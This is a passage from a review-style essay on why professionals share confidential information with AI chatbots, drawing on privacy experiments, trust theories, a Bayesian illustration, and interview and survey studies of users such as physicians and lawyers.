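Providers often respond to privacy concerns by offering more settings. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, suspected that this could backfire, much as drivers who wear seat belts may drive more recklessly. They distinguished control over releasing information from control over who can access it and how they use it. Most of the harm comes from how other people use the information, but the decision a person sees and makes is whether to release it.

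Students at a North American university took part in three experiments. In the first, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for a profile on a planned campus networking site. Half learned that the site would publish their profile, and the rest learned that their profile had a 50% chance of being published. The second group ran less risk because their answers might never appear, but they disclosed less, answering 61.5% of the intrusive questions compared with 80.8% in the first group.

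A profile that may never appear also has less value to its owner, so the students might have lost interest instead of feeling less in control. Brandimarte and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. The gap between the groups was widest for the intrusive questions, which suggests that students were protecting themselves. The groups also wrote answers of about the same length to open questions about their courses, which suggests that they were equally motivated. Lost interest is therefore a less likely explanation, though the randomness may have unsettled students for reasons other than control.

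The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty as well as fellow students could see the site, but adding faculty made less difference when publication was certain. Students also reported more concern about a profile that might be published for students only than about one that would certainly be published for both students and faculty. Focusing on whether their answers would appear seems to have distracted students from who would read them.

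In the third experiment, 134 students answered ten questions about conduct such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, for possible publication in a research bulletin. For one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box to permit publication, either one for the whole survey or one beside each question. All of them could keep an answer private by skipping the question, so the boxes mainly made an existing choice explicit. Compared with the group that had no boxes, the share of answers that students both gave and allowed the researchers to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box and 36 points higher with a box for each question. When a further group could also choose to publish their gender, age and country of birth, all of them agreed, although these details make a person much easier to identify.

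Brandimarte and colleagues attribute the effect of the boxes partly to reduced worry. But when they accounted for how concerned students said they were, the effect shrank by only an eighth to a quarter, which suggests that most of it has another cause. For instance, a box beside each question may make publication look like the expected choice.

A chatbot's settings resemble these boxes. A user who has switched off training may feel that she has dealt with privacy, although the switch does not stop a reviewer or a court from reading her text. But the experiments tested students deciding once about their own secrets. Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape* that most earlier research, including this study, concerns first-time disclosure. The effect could fade as users get used to a setting, and they may not trust the setting at all. In *The Impact of Security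 and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), about a third of participants doubted that chatbot privacy controls would work as promised.

The kind of control also matters. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports that people disclosed less personal information when an AI tool helped them edit the transcript of a chatbot interview before they submitted it. The tool changed what people released as well as how free they felt to release it, so this result does not contradict Brandimarte and colleagues. A direct test would give some users a setting that makes them feel more in control but leaves the actual risk unchanged. If they disclosed no more than users without the setting, the claim that feeling in control increases disclosure would fail, at least for chatbots.

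### Disclosure in a developing relationship

The physician's story resembles a friendship, in which people begin with safe subjects and confide more later. Altman and Taylor described this process in 1973 in their social penetration theory. They distinguished the breadth of disclosure (how many subjects two people discuss) from its depth (how personal the details are). People disclose more as long as the rewards of their exchanges seem to outweigh the drawbacks, and each person's openness encourages the other's. They usually share less personal details quickly and the most private ones slowly, if ever. If the relationship sours, they start to disclose less.

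People sometimes treat chatbots socially. Register and colleagues review research in which users became more comfortable sharing with AI systems as they grew familiar with them, and in which a humanlike manner encouraged people to open up. They also report that some users feel uneasy with a humanlike system and hold back, and that this unease may not pass with time if it comes from fear, frustration or worry about privacy. The benefits of familiarity have worn off with simpler social robots. Register and colleagues therefore call their predictions of greater disclosure tentative.

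The comparison with friendship is weaker still for professional material. The physician reveals nothing about herself when she pastes in a cardiac history, and a chatbot has no private life to reveal in return. The theory fits better when a lawyer tells a chatbot about her exhaustion or a quarrel with a partner at her firm and discloses client details along the way.

Other causes also produce gradual disclosure, so the pattern alone does not confirm the theory. Psychologists have long known that people who have agreed to a small request more readily agree to a larger one (the foot-in-the-door effect). The physician's tasks may also have become more demanding during the year. A change of provider would separate these explanations. If disclosure depends on a relationship, she should be cautious again when she moves from ChatGPT to Claude and open up over the following months. If she pastes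 a whole file into the new chatbot on her first morning, habit or the needs of the task are better explanations. Frequent full disclosure by newcomers would also count against the theory.

### Contextual integrity

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, patients expect their physician to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. People can therefore share a great deal without losing any privacy, because privacy does not require secrecy.

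Register and colleagues set out the five features that define such a flow. The table shows these features for a referral letter that the physician first sends to a cardiologist and then pastes into a chatbot on a consumer account.

| Feature | Letter sent to a cardiologist | Letter pasted into a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Person the information is about | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The physician | The physician |
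| Recipient | A specialist treating the patient | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Type of information | Medical history and test results | Medical history and test results |
| Rule for passing it on | Medical confidentiality | The provider's consumer terms |

The information is equally sensitive in both cases, but in the second it goes to a different recipient under a different rule, and the patient probably agreed to neither. Such a change can still be acceptable. Nissenbaum's method is to identify where a new flow of information departs from existing norms, then judge whether it serves the purposes of the setting, here the patient's wellbeing, and how it affects other interests. A hospital chatbot that catches dangerous drug combinations could pass that test, but a personal account that saves the physician some typing would be less likely to.

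Contextual integrity can explain why disclosure grows even when personal trust does not. When a hospital signs a contract with an AI provider, it changes both the provider's obligations and the rule for passing information on, and physicians may begin to share the next day. Norms can also drift. If everyone on a ward pastes letters into a chatbot, a new colleague may assume the practice is accepted, even though the patients don't know about it.

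Widespread disclosure does not refute contextual integrity as a moral theory, because it could simply mean widespread violation. Critics would have to show that applying the theory leads to bad verdicts, such as accepting a harmful flow of information because it is customary. Researchers can, however, test contextual integrity as an account of how people judge disclosures. If professionals objected equally to sharing a record with a colleague, a contracted provider and a consumer chatbot, and only the sensitivity of the record affected their answers, that would contradict the theory's claim that other features, such as the recipient, also matter.

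### Trust in automation

Long before chatbots, engineers and psychologists studied trust in autopilots and factory controls, where both too much and too little trust can cause problems. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides, but does not fully determine, a person's decision to rely on a machine.

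In this research, people come to trust and rely on a machine that repeatedly does what they want, and they should trust it less when it fails. Muir proposed in 1987 that trust in a machine grows in stages, as it does between people. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe the first stage as forming an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict what the machine will do. The next stage is dependability, and the last is faith that the machine will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen.

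Muir's later work with Moray complicated this order. Operators who had read what an automated system was for began with strong faith in it, and predictability became important only afterwards. Lee and See conclude that the supposed stages are better understood as three kinds of information: performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People can start from any of these and draw conclusions about the others.

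Trust that starts high can fall sharply. According to Lee and See, trust with only one basis is fragile, and so is trust based on the type of system people think they are using, because a single abnormal event can make them doubt that it is that type. A physician who hears that her hospital's chatbot was "built for clinicians" may trust it from the first day, until it invents a laboratory result. People similarly lose trust in a system that raises false alarms, and respond more slowly to its warnings. In one experiment, however, rumours that understated how often false alarms occurred offset this effect. Reputation can therefore sustain trust that a system's record does not justify.

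It would count against this account if people's trust stayed the same when a system's visible performance clearly improved or worsened. Lee and See report that this is nearly true of some people. In several studies, trust changed substantially with a system's capability in some people and relatively little in others.

They also describe how trust in competence might lead to trust in confidentiality. Trust has high functional specificity when a person judges each function of a system separately, and low specificity when she has one opinion of the whole. Mayer and colleagues thought trust was specific to a domain, but Lee and See give a reason it might spread. People feel trust as well as reason about it, and in their model the feeling influences the reasoning more than the reverse. Fifty good letters could make the physician feel warmly toward the whole product, including the parts she has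 never seen.

### An illustration: 200 uneventful uses

Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change a belief, lets us compare what the physician could reasonably learn about the tool's competence and about its confidentiality. In this invented example, she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the tool is incompetent and a 30% chance that it is unsafe with data. An incompetent tool makes a visible error in 5% of uses. An unsafe one causes harm that she can see in 0.1% of uses, since a leak may come to light years later or never. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example also assumes that a competent tool never makes a visible error, a safe one never causes visible harm, and each use is independent.

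She then uses the tool 200 times and nothing goes wrong. An incompetent tool has a 95% chance of getting through one use without a visible error, so its chance of getting through all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. For an unsafe tool, the chance of 200 uses without visible harm is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.819. A good tool would produce the same quiet record with certainty. In each case, her new doubt is the probability that the tool is bad and the record is quiet, divided by the total probability of a quiet record:

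Incompetent: (0.30 × 0.000035) ÷ (0.30 × 0.000035 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.000015, or 0.0015%

Unsafe with data: (0.30 × 0.819) ÷ (0.30 × 0.819 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 0.26, or 26%

| Uneventful uses | Doubt about competence | Doubt about data safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 13% | 29.6% |
| 50 | 3% | 29% |
| 200 | 0.0015% | 26% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 14% |

She learns a great deal about the tool's competence by using it, but very little about its confidentiality. She needs 74 uneventful uses to bring her doubt about competence below 1%, and almost 3,750 to do the same for confidentiality. If harm from an unsafe tool never became visible to her, her doubt about confidentiality would stay at 30% however long she used it. The competence figures also depend on what she notices. An invented reference that she misses counts as an uneventful use, so the table overstates what she learns if she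 rarely checks the output.

She could learn about data safety much faster from other evidence, such as an independent audit. Suppose an audit would give a clean report to 90% of safe providers and 30% of unsafe ones. One clean report would lower her estimate of the chance that the provider is unsafe from 30% to 12.5%, slightly more than 1,000 uses with no sign of a problem would.

An error is more informative than a clean use, but how much it should matter depends on when it happens. Suppose, more realistically, that competent tools also make visible errors, in 1% of uses. An error on the physician's first attempt should raise her doubt about the tool's competence from 30% to 68%. After 200 clean uses, the same error should leave her doubt at about 0.06%. The expectation-confirmation model suggests that the later error would matter more to her, because earlier successes raise expectations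 and make an error more disappointing. If experienced users abandon a tool after one mistake, they are reacting to disappointment rather than weighing the whole record.

The calculation describes what a careful person would conclude, but people may conclude something else. If the physician's trust in the tool's competence and in its confidentiality rise together while her account, contract and knowledge of the provider stay the same, her trust in its competence has probably increased her trust in its confidentiality.

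## What professionals say in interviews

People may learn little about data safety by using a chatbot. In early 2024, Nirschl and colleagues asked 224 people to mark eleven statements about ChatGPT's handling of data as true, false or unsure for their paper *Chat First, Worry Later*. Participants got 36% right on average, and their scores were almost unrelated to how often they used ChatGPT at work (a correlation of 0.08).

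The average is low partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, whereas someone who guessed true or false every time would have got about half right. Some of the errors still matter for disclosure. Nirschl and colleagues report that 90% wrongly believed ChatGPT's privacy policy guaranteed the anonymity of personal information. An employee who believes this has little reason to remove a customer's name, and may have felt comfortable from the first day.

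About 54% of the participants knew of no policy on AI tools at their workplace. Among them, people with stronger privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often (a correlation of -0.23), while among participants with a policy, privacy concerns and frequency of use were unrelated. Nirschl and colleagues infer that people fall back on their own judgement without guidance from their employer. That is plausible, but the groups were small, and a gap this large between the two correlations would appear about one time in ten even if policies made no difference. Participants with a policy also used ChatGPT for more kinds of task, 3.3 on average against 2.7, so an employer's permission may widen use without increasing trust.

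Nirschl and colleagues did not ask what participants had typed in or whether their attitudes had changed. Two of the researchers, Glas and Pernul, had worked on an earlier interview study that came closer to both questions.

### Seventeen ChatGPT users in Germany

Kimbel, Glas and Pernul (2024), in *Security and Privacy Perspectives on Using ChatGPT at the Workplace*, interviewed 17 people from 15 organisations between September and November 2023. The interviewees included software developers, engineers, marketing staff, a primary school teacher and two chief executives. All used ChatGPT for work, seven of them daily, and all but one had the free version. The interviews averaged just under 16 minutes.

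Everyone agreed that they should keep sensitive data out of ChatGPT. They mainly meant details about customers and colleagues, but some also mentioned cost figures or source code. Seven said they used ChatGPT only for tasks that involved nothing confidential, such as writing texts for publication. Others used it for emails and similar documents after removing or replacing the sensitive parts. Most worried about what happened to their data, and some feared leaks, but only two mentioned that OpenAI's staff might read their chats. Only two people reported any guidance from their organisation, which one of them described as informal, so most had worked out these habits for themselves.

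The clearest account of change came from a business development manager at a very large company, who used ChatGPT daily. The manager said that people are wary in the beginning, but eventually "you use it every day anyway, it doesn't matter". This fits the common account, except that the worry faded through routine, and the manager gave no reason to think the data had become any safer. The manager was also generalising, and Kimbel and colleagues don't describe the manager entering anything confidential.

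An application developer admitted that she sometimes forgot to remove customers' names from her prompts, although she knew she should not share sensitive data. These disclosures came from inattention, so we can't infer from them whether she trusted OpenAI.

Others were comfortable for reasons that did not depend on experience with ChatGPT. A research assistant didn't care what OpenAI learned about their interests because Google already knew them. An engineer wanted the model to improve and was happy to give the company something in return. But both were talking about their own data, and the engineer considered internal source code sensitive.

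Privacy settings played almost no part. Three of the 17 knew that they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats, but none of the three said they had done so. When the interviewers told the other 14 about the option, only two showed interest. Some preferred to keep their chat history, and a head of digital marketing left training on, doubting that switching it off would work. Brandimarte and colleagues found that a feeling of control can increase disclosure, but a setting can hardly give that feeling to people who don't know about it or doubt that it works.

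### Professionals with more to lose

Few of the German interviewees worked in professions with strict duties of confidentiality. *I Always Felt that Something Was Wrong* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews in Chinese with 24 professionals, including lawyers, court clerks, a surgeon, a nurse, a journalist, auditors and financial analysts. All had spent at least three years in their jobs, but nine had no knowledge of AI, and the researchers explained the basics before each interview. The study is therefore better evidence of how professionals approach these tools than of how they are affected by long-term use.

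Fourteen of the 24 interviewees deliberately distorted or obscured what they entered. Asked why they tried to follow the rules, 14 mentioned their own or their organisation's reputation, nine the loss of a licence and eight fines. These are mostly consequences for the professional. A court clerk, however, said that accepting the punishment would not be enough if client information leaked, because she was responsible for the client.

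Five interviewees had not realised that a language model could raise compliance problems. A business lawyer said she and her colleagues already recorded conversations with clients and ran them through iFlytek, a Chinese transcription tool that also extracts key points. She said GPT now served the same purpose. She had no obvious reluctance to use it, because she saw the chatbot as another piece of office software. A livestreamer began using AI because her colleagues used it and praised the results, and she paid little attention to the rules. Her account fits social influence, as described in the unified theory of acceptance, better than it fits a gradual growth of trust.

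A financial analyst described a difficulty peculiar to chatbots. Her workplace barred her from storing data on Baidu's cloud drive or uploading meeting records to Tencent's meeting software from a non-corporate account. She could follow those rules easily because uploading a file means pressing a button. With a chatbot, a user can reveal a client's situation one answer at a time without ever deciding to share it.

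*Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (Hu, Yao and Lu, 2025) also reports on 12 men and 12 women from eight industries. The two papers probably draw on the same interviews, so they should not count as independent confirmations. However, the later one quotes a management consultant and a corporate counsel, job titles missing from the earlier paper's list of participants. The consultant compared using a language model to "throwing my trade secrets into a black box" and feared losing the client and the credibility built over a career. The corporate counsel's company had no formal AI policy, which left employees to work in a grey area.

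Lawyers with more experience of AI gave less uniform answers. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025) reports interviews with 22 legal professionals from several countries, who averaged 16.5 years in the profession. Twenty of them used commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers mainly wanted reactions to three prototype tools, so confidentiality came up mostly when they asked about risks and choosing software.

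One participant said that AI "has taken over a huge portion of my reading" and named Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, as a favourite. But several others would adopt a tool only if it met conditions on confidentiality, storage or training. One required top-level enterprise security and a ban on training external models with the organisation's data. A self-described fan of AI had no additional worries, which may have been reasonable because this person was one of two who used custom-built tools.

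These lawyers' views fit Mayer and colleagues' claim that trust is specific to a domain. Many found AI useful for summaries and first drafts but still wanted separate assurances about data. Much of what they refused to delegate, such as approving the final text and managing client relationships, had nothing to do with confidentiality. We cannot tell whether they once demanded stronger assurances, because we have no interviews from their first months with AI.

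### Workarounds and their weaknesses

Interviewees described many compromises between refusing to use a chatbot and pasting in a whole file. The table combines those from the German, Chinese-language and legal interviews.

| Workaround | Example from the interviews | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI only for harmless tasks | Seven of the 17 people in Germany did this | It rules out tasks that need confidential details, and users can misjudge what is confidential |
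| Removing or changing names | Five of Hu and colleagues' 24 professionals used pseudonyms | Users forget, and the remaining details can identify someone |
| Writing with dummy text | A configuration manager used placeholders and put in the real content afterwards | It suits templates, but a chatbot cannot summarise content that it never receives |
| Cutting the key content | A researcher deleted keywords, results and important arguments before asking for better wording | The tool cannot improve the missing parts, and the rest may reveal the topic |
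| Rewriting with false details | Four professionals mixed fact with fiction | The answer may depend on a false detail, or the detail may end up in the final document |
| Keeping prompts vague | Five professionals limited how much they explained | The answers are less specific and less useful |
| Splitting off short extracts | A livestreamer entered only snippets | Every snippet still reaches the provider, which can store them under one account |
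| Relying on the provider's terms | An IT auditor reasoned that a provider that broke its promises would share the blame | Shared blame does not undo a leak |
| Using approved tools | An actuary used only software that his company or client permitted | Approval protects data only as far as the contract does, and a poor approved tool tempts people to use another |

Employers also rely on removing names. Of the 103 participants in Nirschl and colleagues' survey whose employers had a policy, 47 said it required them to anonymise or de-identify their input, the most common rule. But a lecturer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said her field was so small that peers might recognise her data from a few hints. Strangers may also be able to identify the people behind anonymised text, because AI agents can now search the web for them, the subject of *AgentDoxx* (2026).

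Names may also be less valuable than the rest of a document. One of the legal professionals worried that a leak could expose negotiation patterns and internal thinking as well as the documents themselves. Suppose a lawyer replaces both companies' names in a draft contract and asks an AI tool how far her client should lower its price. The prompt still contains the client's bargaining position, and anyone who knows about the deal could identify the client.

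The snippet method rests on a simpler mistake, the livestreamer's belief that "only my computer knows" what she had entered. Hu and colleagues link such beliefs partly to trust in well-known technology companies.

Every method of disguising text takes time, so the desire to save time can discourage people from doing it. A software developer said that having to filter information repeatedly would add to his burden and defeat the tool's purpose. If a chatbot saves a physician 30 minutes on a report but she spends 20 of them removing identifying details, skipping that step would triple her gain from 10 minutes to 30. She has a reason to skip it on every busy day, even if her opinion of the provider never changes. Checking the output also takes time, and an analyst quoted in the 2025 paper complained that it merely added to the "auditing" workload.

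### Closeness or usefulness

People who use AI companions describe coming to share information in a different way. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, in February and March 2025. One user shared only basic things at first, but began to reveal more as the companion felt more human "day by day". Several said the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its emotional tone made the relationship feel meaningful, and some of them shared more than they had intended. Social penetration theory predicts this pattern.

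In the work interviews, professionals said they used AI because it was fast, wrote well or was already used by colleagues. None of the studies describes anyone who entered a client's details because they felt close to a chatbot. One user of a companion chatbot, however, was more careful with ChatGPT, "the very intelligent box that I put information into", than with a companion that seemed to have an identity.

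Users also differed in how they felt about AI tools storing their information. Several companion users worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it having too much data, because their relationship with the companion depended on the shared history. One legal professional, by contrast, kept a library of prompts outside the AI platform so that the platform would not retain the information.

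The two routes overlap more than this suggests. The user who opened up day by day also mentioned finding that the companion "had more abilities", which is a point about usefulness. And work tools can improve with more information about the user. Swoopes and colleagues mention custom tools personalised with a lawyer's profile, clients and role. A lawyer using such a tool could disclose more each month for purely practical reasons, and her pattern of disclosure would look much like that of a deepening friendship.

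Usefulness explains the work interviews better than closeness does, but the evidence is limited because the researchers did not set out to ask professionals about closeness. Researchers could learn more by observing what users do when their employer offers a safer tool that works equally well. People who disclose to get results should readily move their confidential tasks to it, while those who feel attached to a particular chatbot would be slower to leave and might keep confiding in it about work.

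### Where people held firm

Some interviewees set limits on their use of AI even when they liked it or used it a lot. The actuary said he would refuse software that his company or client had not approved, "no matter how awesome that software is". He thought he could lose his licence and his job over a serious violation, and that the whole industry would hear about it. The chief executive of a technology company in Germany used ChatGPT daily but left the company's name out of prompts.

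One legal professional let AI help with grammar, formatting, tone and persuasion, but not with the legal substance. Another avoided tools such as Copilot to protect critical records, and thought that assistants built into everyday software were riskier than tools people open on purpose. Users of AI companions described intimacy with them, but several withheld their full names, photos or social security numbers, and four used false names.

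Most of these limits are easy to apply because a user can see at once whether a prompt contains a company name or an identity number, or whether a program is on the approved list. It is much harder to notice that an anonymous paragraph reveals a negotiating strategy. If this explains why the limits lasted, professionals could keep their rules about names for years while the substance of what they share becomes more sensitive. The interviews are too few to establish that, and "long use" in the German study meant less than a year with ChatGPT.

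### What interviews can miss

The three work samples had 17, 24 and 22 people, many of whom the researchers found through personal or professional networks. Samples this small can show that a practice exists, but they may easily miss it. If one worker in ten regularly pasted confidential files into a chatbot, even a random sample of 17 honest workers would include none of them about one time in six (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). Surveys are better for measuring how common sharing is.

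None of the studies re-interviewed participants later, so their evidence of change depends on memory. People may remember their early views as closer to their present ones than they were, which would hide a real shift. Or someone who now shares freely may exaggerate her early caution, because a gradual, considered change sounds more responsible than carelessness from the start. The business development manager's remark about fading worry could be such an exaggeration, and the work interviews contain little else on how attitudes changed.

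Interviewees also have reasons to hide how they use AI. *Configuration Work* (2025), a study of how people use language models in their jobs, found that many workers conceal or play down their use when asked, and withhold the practices they consider more problematic. Pride may contribute. The title of *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study across many sectors, implies that undetected use is a mark of skill.

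For this reason, an admission is stronger evidence than a denial. The developer who forgot to remove customers' names gained nothing by admitting it, whereas all 17 people in Germany had an incentive to say they avoided sensitive data. Kimbel and colleagues warn that participants may have described the behaviour they thought others expected.

Even a large interview study can miss breaches of confidentiality, because people may not admit to them. Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about their work with AI. According to The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds*, many of the creative workers hid their use from colleagues. They told the AI interviewer this, but admitting to a breach of confidentiality is riskier, especially when an AI company is collecting the answers.

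*Configuration Work* invited people to a studio away from their workplace to encourage candour. There they could re-enact how they used AI and talk about their hesitations. Watching someone write a prompt can reveal habits she would not think to mention, although she still chooses which prompts to show.

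## What one-time surveys show

Large surveys can estimate how many professionals share sensitive material with AI tools, but the estimates depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the questions.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that break their organisation's policies and to uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools.

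That would make disclosure ordinary behaviour at work, but the figure covers a wide range of acts. The researchers' examples of sensitive information are financial, sales and customer information. A bookkeeper who pasted in last month's sales and a lawyer who pasted in a client's divorce papers could both count, although only the lawyer would have broken a duty of professional secrecy. The figure also counts people who uploaded something once together with those who do it every week.

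It also matters whether the figure describes all employees or only those who use AI at work. About 58% use it regularly, so almost half of that group would be little more than a quarter of the workforce. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, yet almost half admitted to breaking policies. Some may have been thinking of general rules on confidential data, or the two figures may describe different groups.

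Asking employees about their colleagues produces a higher figure but weaker evidence. Three in five had seen or heard of others using AI tools inappropriately, which could be true even if misuse is rare. If only one worker in 20 misused AI tools and everyone knew the habits of 20 colleagues, about 64% of workers would know of at least one offender (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

Employees probably underreport their own behavior, since over half avoid revealing when they have used AI for their work. KPMG, which sells advice on managing AI, helped fund the study, though the university team conducted it independently.

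### What 357 Swedish physicians volunteered

Petersson, Irgang and colleagues asked much more open questions in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*. They surveyed 357 physicians in December 2023 and January 2024. Their results cannot show how common shadow AI is among Swedish physicians, because a screening question excluded those who did not use AI at work. The survey also defined AI broadly, to include medical image recognition and wearable devices, so a physician who used only approved imaging software could take part.

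One of the main questions was "How has AI changed the way you perform your work tasks?" The others concerned which functions would make work easier, what had influenced the physicians' decision to use or avoid AI, and what made AI hard to introduce in health care. None of the main questions mentioned unapproved tools or patient data, but some physicians described using tools that their employers had not approved, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. Petersson and colleagues had not expected this, and restarted their analysis to study it.

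One physician had removed identifying details from a patient's medical history, examination findings and test results, then entered them into ChatGPT to get possible diagnoses. Another had entered information from complex radiology reports to produce letters that patients could understand, and did not mention removing anything. Both physicians volunteered this information, which makes it credible. The survey shows that some physicians were already entering clinical material in 2023, but not how many. The researchers did not count how many physicians mentioned ChatGPT, and those who didn't mention it may still have used it.

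### A path model of willingness to disclose

Other researchers have tried to explain disclosure by measuring several attitudes at once. In *Decoding User Disclosure Intentions in Generative AI*, Niu, Mazhar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,034 users of chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek in China over two days in January 2025. They added trust and privacy concerns to the technology acceptance model but did not measure the model's original factors, perceived usefulness and ease of use. Instead, they asked whether users saw the AI as autonomous (able to plan and carry out tasks on its own) and empathetic (able to understand and value them).

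Niu and colleagues analysed the answers with a path model, which researchers usually draw as boxes joined by arrows. In this one, arrows lead from autonomy and empathy to trust and privacy concerns, and from all four to willingness to disclose. The number on each arrow is the strength of the link when the other factors pointing to the same box stay constant. It is positive if the two rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises.

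| Factor | Link with trust | Link with privacy concerns | Direct link with willingness to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 0.215 | −0.322 | 0.160 |
| Perceived empathy | 0.504 | −0.335 | 0.143 |
| Trust | | | 0.095 |
| Privacy concerns | | | −0.541 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. To convert the last row roughly into points on the questionnaire's five-point scale, suppose two users trust the AI equally and see it as equally autonomous and empathetic, but one scores 1.2 points higher on privacy concerns. The model predicts that the more worried user will score about half a point lower on willingness to disclose. If the two instead differed only in trust, by half a point (a typical difference in this sample), the more trusting user would score less than a tenth of a point higher.

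Multiplying the numbers along a route gives the strength of an indirect link. Users who found the AI more empathetic had fewer privacy concerns, and users with fewer concerns were more willing to disclose. The indirect link between empathy and willingness to disclose through privacy concerns is −0.335 × −0.541, or 0.181. The link through trust is weaker, at 0.504 × 0.095, or 0.048.

Trust may look so weak because of what the questions covered. Three of the four statements about trust are about whether the AI is believable, credible and accurate, which is mostly trust in competence. The fourth calls AI platforms trustworthy without specifying in what respect. The privacy statements are about whether a platform collects too much personal information, shares it with other users, uses it for purposes the user did not agree to, or lacks safeguards. Someone who disagrees with the privacy statements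 has something close to trust in confidentiality. On this reading, people who trust an AI's answers are only slightly more willing to disclose information than people who are equally confident about how their data is handled but trust the answers less.

In the Melbourne study, Gillespie and colleagues found that people were more sceptical of AI's safety and security than of its technical ability. This result also supports the distinction between the two kinds of trust.

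The link with privacy concerns is probably inflated, because one of the statements used to measure them is that the respondent often thinks twice before giving personal information to an AI platform. That is close to a measure of reluctance to disclose, so we would expect it to predict low willingness to disclose. Niu and colleagues also collected all the answers at the same time, so they had to assume which factors influence which. People who have already shared a lot without noticing any harm may report fewer concerns as a result.

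The study also does not answer the question about experience. Niu and colleagues recorded how long people had used generative AI, which was more than a year for almost two thirds of them, but did not include length of use in their path model. All the statements about disclosure concerned the users' own information, so the answers may be a poor guide to what a physician does with a patient's file.

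### When a leak seems remote

For confidential work data, the better evidence comes from *Far Enough to Share* (Frank, Tharwat and Pocher, 2025), which analysed the answers of 198 employed ChatGPT users. Each read one of eight randomly assigned versions of a story about Alex, an employee who has a deadline and wants ChatGPT to analyse sensitive data. His company requires him to anonymise the data first, but he decides that this would take too long and uses ChatGPT anyway. Participants rated how likely they were to do the same.

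The versions varied in psychological distance, or how far away the possible security incident would seem. An incident is distant if it would happen to other people, in another place or much later, or if it is unlikely. Participants were more willing to act like Alex when the incident was distant in place (a standardised coefficient of 0.319), time (0.446) or likelihood (0.414). But on the social dimension, they were significantly more willing when the incident was close (0.305).

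If this holds for the physician, the thought of a leak that seems improbable or years away will do little to stop her from pasting in a file. A year without trouble might make a leak feel more remote, but the researchers did not test this.

The experiment behind these numbers was weak. It had about 25 participants per version, though the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 31. They also did not report a direct test of the distant versions against the near ones. For time, the coefficient was significant for the distant version (0.446) and narrowly missed significance for the near version (0.224), which doesn't establish that the two versions differed.

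Another problem is that the version meant to make a leak seem unlikely may have led some participants to think harm was probable. In it, Alex believes that nobody will compromise the data, but the text adds that there would be "a high likelihood" of a privacy risk if someone did. Participants then rated whether they too would have disregarded "the likely risk". Frank and colleagues did not check how participants had understood the text.

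The researchers also excluded 63 of the 290 people they surveyed because they found the story unrealistic. Some may have found it unrealistic because nobody at their workplace would behave like Alex. Removing them could make the remaining sample look more willing to break the rule than employees in general.

Neither privacy concerns (−0.044) nor perceived benefits (−0.064) had a detectable link with willingness to copy Alex. The second result bears directly on the common account, because participants who rated ChatGPT higher for making them faster, more productive and better at their work were no more willing to give it sensitive data. However, all of them already used AI at least weekly, so most probably found it useful, and a link could easily go undetected in a small sample with similar ratings.

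The result for privacy concerns seems to conflict with the strong link that Niu and colleagues found, but the two studies asked about disclosing different people's information. Both asked respondents how concerned they were about the privacy of their own information. Niu and colleagues then asked about disclosing that same information, while the story about Alex concerned a client's data. An employee may worry that ChatGPT tracks her personally and still treat a client's data as her company's problem.

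### Concerned users who share anyway

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 ChatGPT users in the United States about their attitudes and use. About 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, their concern about the privacy of their own ChatGPT conversations averaged 63.6, and their belief that such conversations would stay private averaged 40.0.

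Although 82% of respondents considered chats sensitive, many used ChatGPT for delicate subjects: 47% discussed health and wellness, 35% personal finances, about 27% mental health and 13% legal guidance. At least 29% must have both considered chats sensitive and discussed health (82 + 47 − 100).

However, the list of topics doesn't show how much people disclosed. Someone who asks which foods contain iron and someone who uploads her blood tests would both count as discussing health, though only the second reveals anything about herself. More than half also used ChatGPT to support their job, but this doesn't show whether they entered anything confidential. The survey is good evidence that people with reservations keep using chatbots for private matters, but weaker evidence about how much they reveal.

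Tran and colleagues also tested Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Each respondent judged 30 short descriptions of someone obtaining their ChatGPT conversations. The descriptions varied at random in the recipient, its location and purpose, the type of conversation, and whether the user had consented. They also varied in whether anyone had anonymised the conversations or removed identifying details.

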